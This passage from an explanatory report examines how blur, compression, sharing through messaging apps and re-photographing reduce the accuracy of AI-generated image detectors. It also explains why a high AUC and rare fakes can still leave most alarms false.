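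Among single alterations, blur reduced detector performance the most in two studies. The detector in *Do Transformations Reveal the Truth?* (2026) was 93.4% accurate after JPEG compression, 92.7% after added noise and 86.6% after blur. All three together lowered accuracy to 84.9%. In *RED* (2026), which covers 18 generators, blur cut the detector's average precision from 98.0% to 92.4%, while compression at quality 50 cut it only to 96.5%. Blur removes the fine detail that these detectors use. However, another detector in the *RED* test still scored 95.4% after blurring, and the ranking of alterations depends on how strong each one is.

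### Images sent through apps or photographed again

The contest imitated online sharing with software, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, used actual online services. Their collection, RRDataset, has 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, many showing wars, disasters and other news subjects. They sent every image through services such as WhatsApp, Instagram and X two to six times. They also made "re-digitised" versions by printing and scanning the images, or by photographing them on paper, on a screen or from a projector.

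They trained 16 detectors on older generated images and then on part of RRDataset, and tested a 17th as released. They also tested ten general-purpose AI models that accept images. The table gives results for some of them.

| Detector | Original fakes caught (%) | After sharing (%) | After re-digitisation (%) | Re-digitised real images called real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 93.5 | 92.8 | 64.3 | 96.2 |
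| AIDE | 79.0 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 83.1 |
| Wang and colleagues' 2020 detector | 72.4 | 65.7 | 43.1 | 86.7 |
| DNF | 90.6 | 91.0 | 0.05 | 99.98 |
| SAFE | 98.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 98.8 |
| GPT-4o (general-purpose) | 96.3 | 79.4 | 69.2 | 76.9 |

DRCT had the best overall accuracy, 89.6%. SAFE was the best at catching original fakes, but after sharing it called nearly every image real and so missed almost all the fakes. If the original real and generated files differed in format, SAFE may have relied on that difference, which sharing would have removed. People also caught fewer fakes after sharing and re-digitisation. A newer detector, described in *Frequency-Aware Semantic Fusion with Gated Injection for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026), did better than its rivals on RRDataset but also lost accuracy under both conditions.

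In *SPECTRA-Net* (May 2026), Arab, Achouri and Bouziane tested whether simple alterations to training images can prepare a detector for images that have been shared or re-digitised. They trained their detector on RRDataset images in five stages, blurring and compressing the images more strongly each time. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Original images | After sharing | After re-digitisation |
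|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training on RRDataset | 84.0 | 71.2 | 67.4 |
| Stage 1, unaltered images | 92.2 | 69.6 | 73.3 |
| Stage 4, heavy blur and compression | 88.3 | 90.6 | 84.4 |

Training on software blur and JPEG compression raised the detector's accuracy on shared images by 21 percentage points, even though these alterations don't exactly reproduce what a messaging app or a printer does. Some of the gain could come from longer training, since each stage continued from the one before. But on original images, the detector called 22% of the real ones fake, up from 6%.

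### What a high AUC leaves out

After stage 1, SPECTRA-Net had an AUC of 0.894 on shared images but missed 60% of the fakes. AUC measures only whether fakes score higher than real images. To label an image, a detector also needs a threshold, and SPECTRA-Net's was 0.5. Sharing had lowered most fakes' scores below 0.5, though they were still usually higher than those of real images. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) therefore reports both AUC and accuracy at a fixed threshold, and treats accuracy as the more practical measure.

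Even a well-chosen threshold can produce mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose that 1% of images are generated, and that a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images. Out of 100,000 images, 1,000 are fake and the detector catches 950 of them. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 real ones. Only 950 of its 5,900 alarms are right, which is about 16%. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the general formula:

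share of alarms that are right = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of images that are generated, T is the share of generated images the detector catches, and F is the share of real images it flags. Reducing F makes the most difference. If a detector catches only 90% of generated images but flags 1% of real ones, 48% of the images it flags are generated.

The contest reported only AUC. To estimate from it how well MICV's detector would perform in use, we assume that the detector's outputs for real and generated images follow bell curves of equal width. For the table, we again assume that 1% of images are generated.

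| Real images flagged | Altered fakes caught | Alarms that are right, altered images | Untouched fakes caught | Alarms that are right, untouched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 15% | 99% | 17% |
| 1% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 35% | 78% | 81% | 89% |

With altered images, a user who wants more than half of the alarms to be right would miss at least 43% of the fakes. The contest was also too small to measure such low false-alarm rates. Each test had about 625 altered real images, so a detector that flags 0.1% of them would be expected to flag fewer than one.

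The share of generated images varies widely from place to place. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) examined about 15 million Twitter profile pictures and classified 7,723 of them, or 0.052%, as generated. At that rate, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct for the detector that catches 95% of generated images and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. The share has probably risen since, and it may be far higher among pictures that someone already suspects, which would make an alarm much more likely to be correct.

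### Fakes that had actually circulated

In *WildAIGC-Bench* (October 2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had been on the winning NTIRE team, collected images that people had actually encountered. They used news reports and fact-checks to find 600 generated or edited images, and added 638 real photographs of similar subjects. They then tested 24 systems, though not the winning NTIRE entry, and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on fakes and accuracy on real photographs.

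The best system, Google's general-purpose model Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 79.2%. It caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. If 1% of images were fake, about 28% of the images it flagged would be fake. The specialised detectors did much worse. One trained by Yu and colleagues averaged 95.0% on eight earlier collections but 60.6% on this one, where it missed 77% of the fakes. At least three quarters of the systems missed the same 222 fakes, 37% of the total.

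General-purpose models sometimes use clues outside the picture. For 126 fakes, Yu and colleagues had both the file as posted and a version cropped to the picture alone. Gemini detected 78% of the posted files but only 60% of the cropped ones, partly because cropping could remove watermarks and captions.

Some of the fakes are photographs in which someone changed only a small part, so most of their pixels may still come from a camera. The low scores are therefore not direct evidence that generators are close to perfect. Yu and colleagues had the original photograph for 20 of these edits, and for 17 of them most systems called both versions real. In one case, someone erased two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted the edited version as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original and flagged the edited version.
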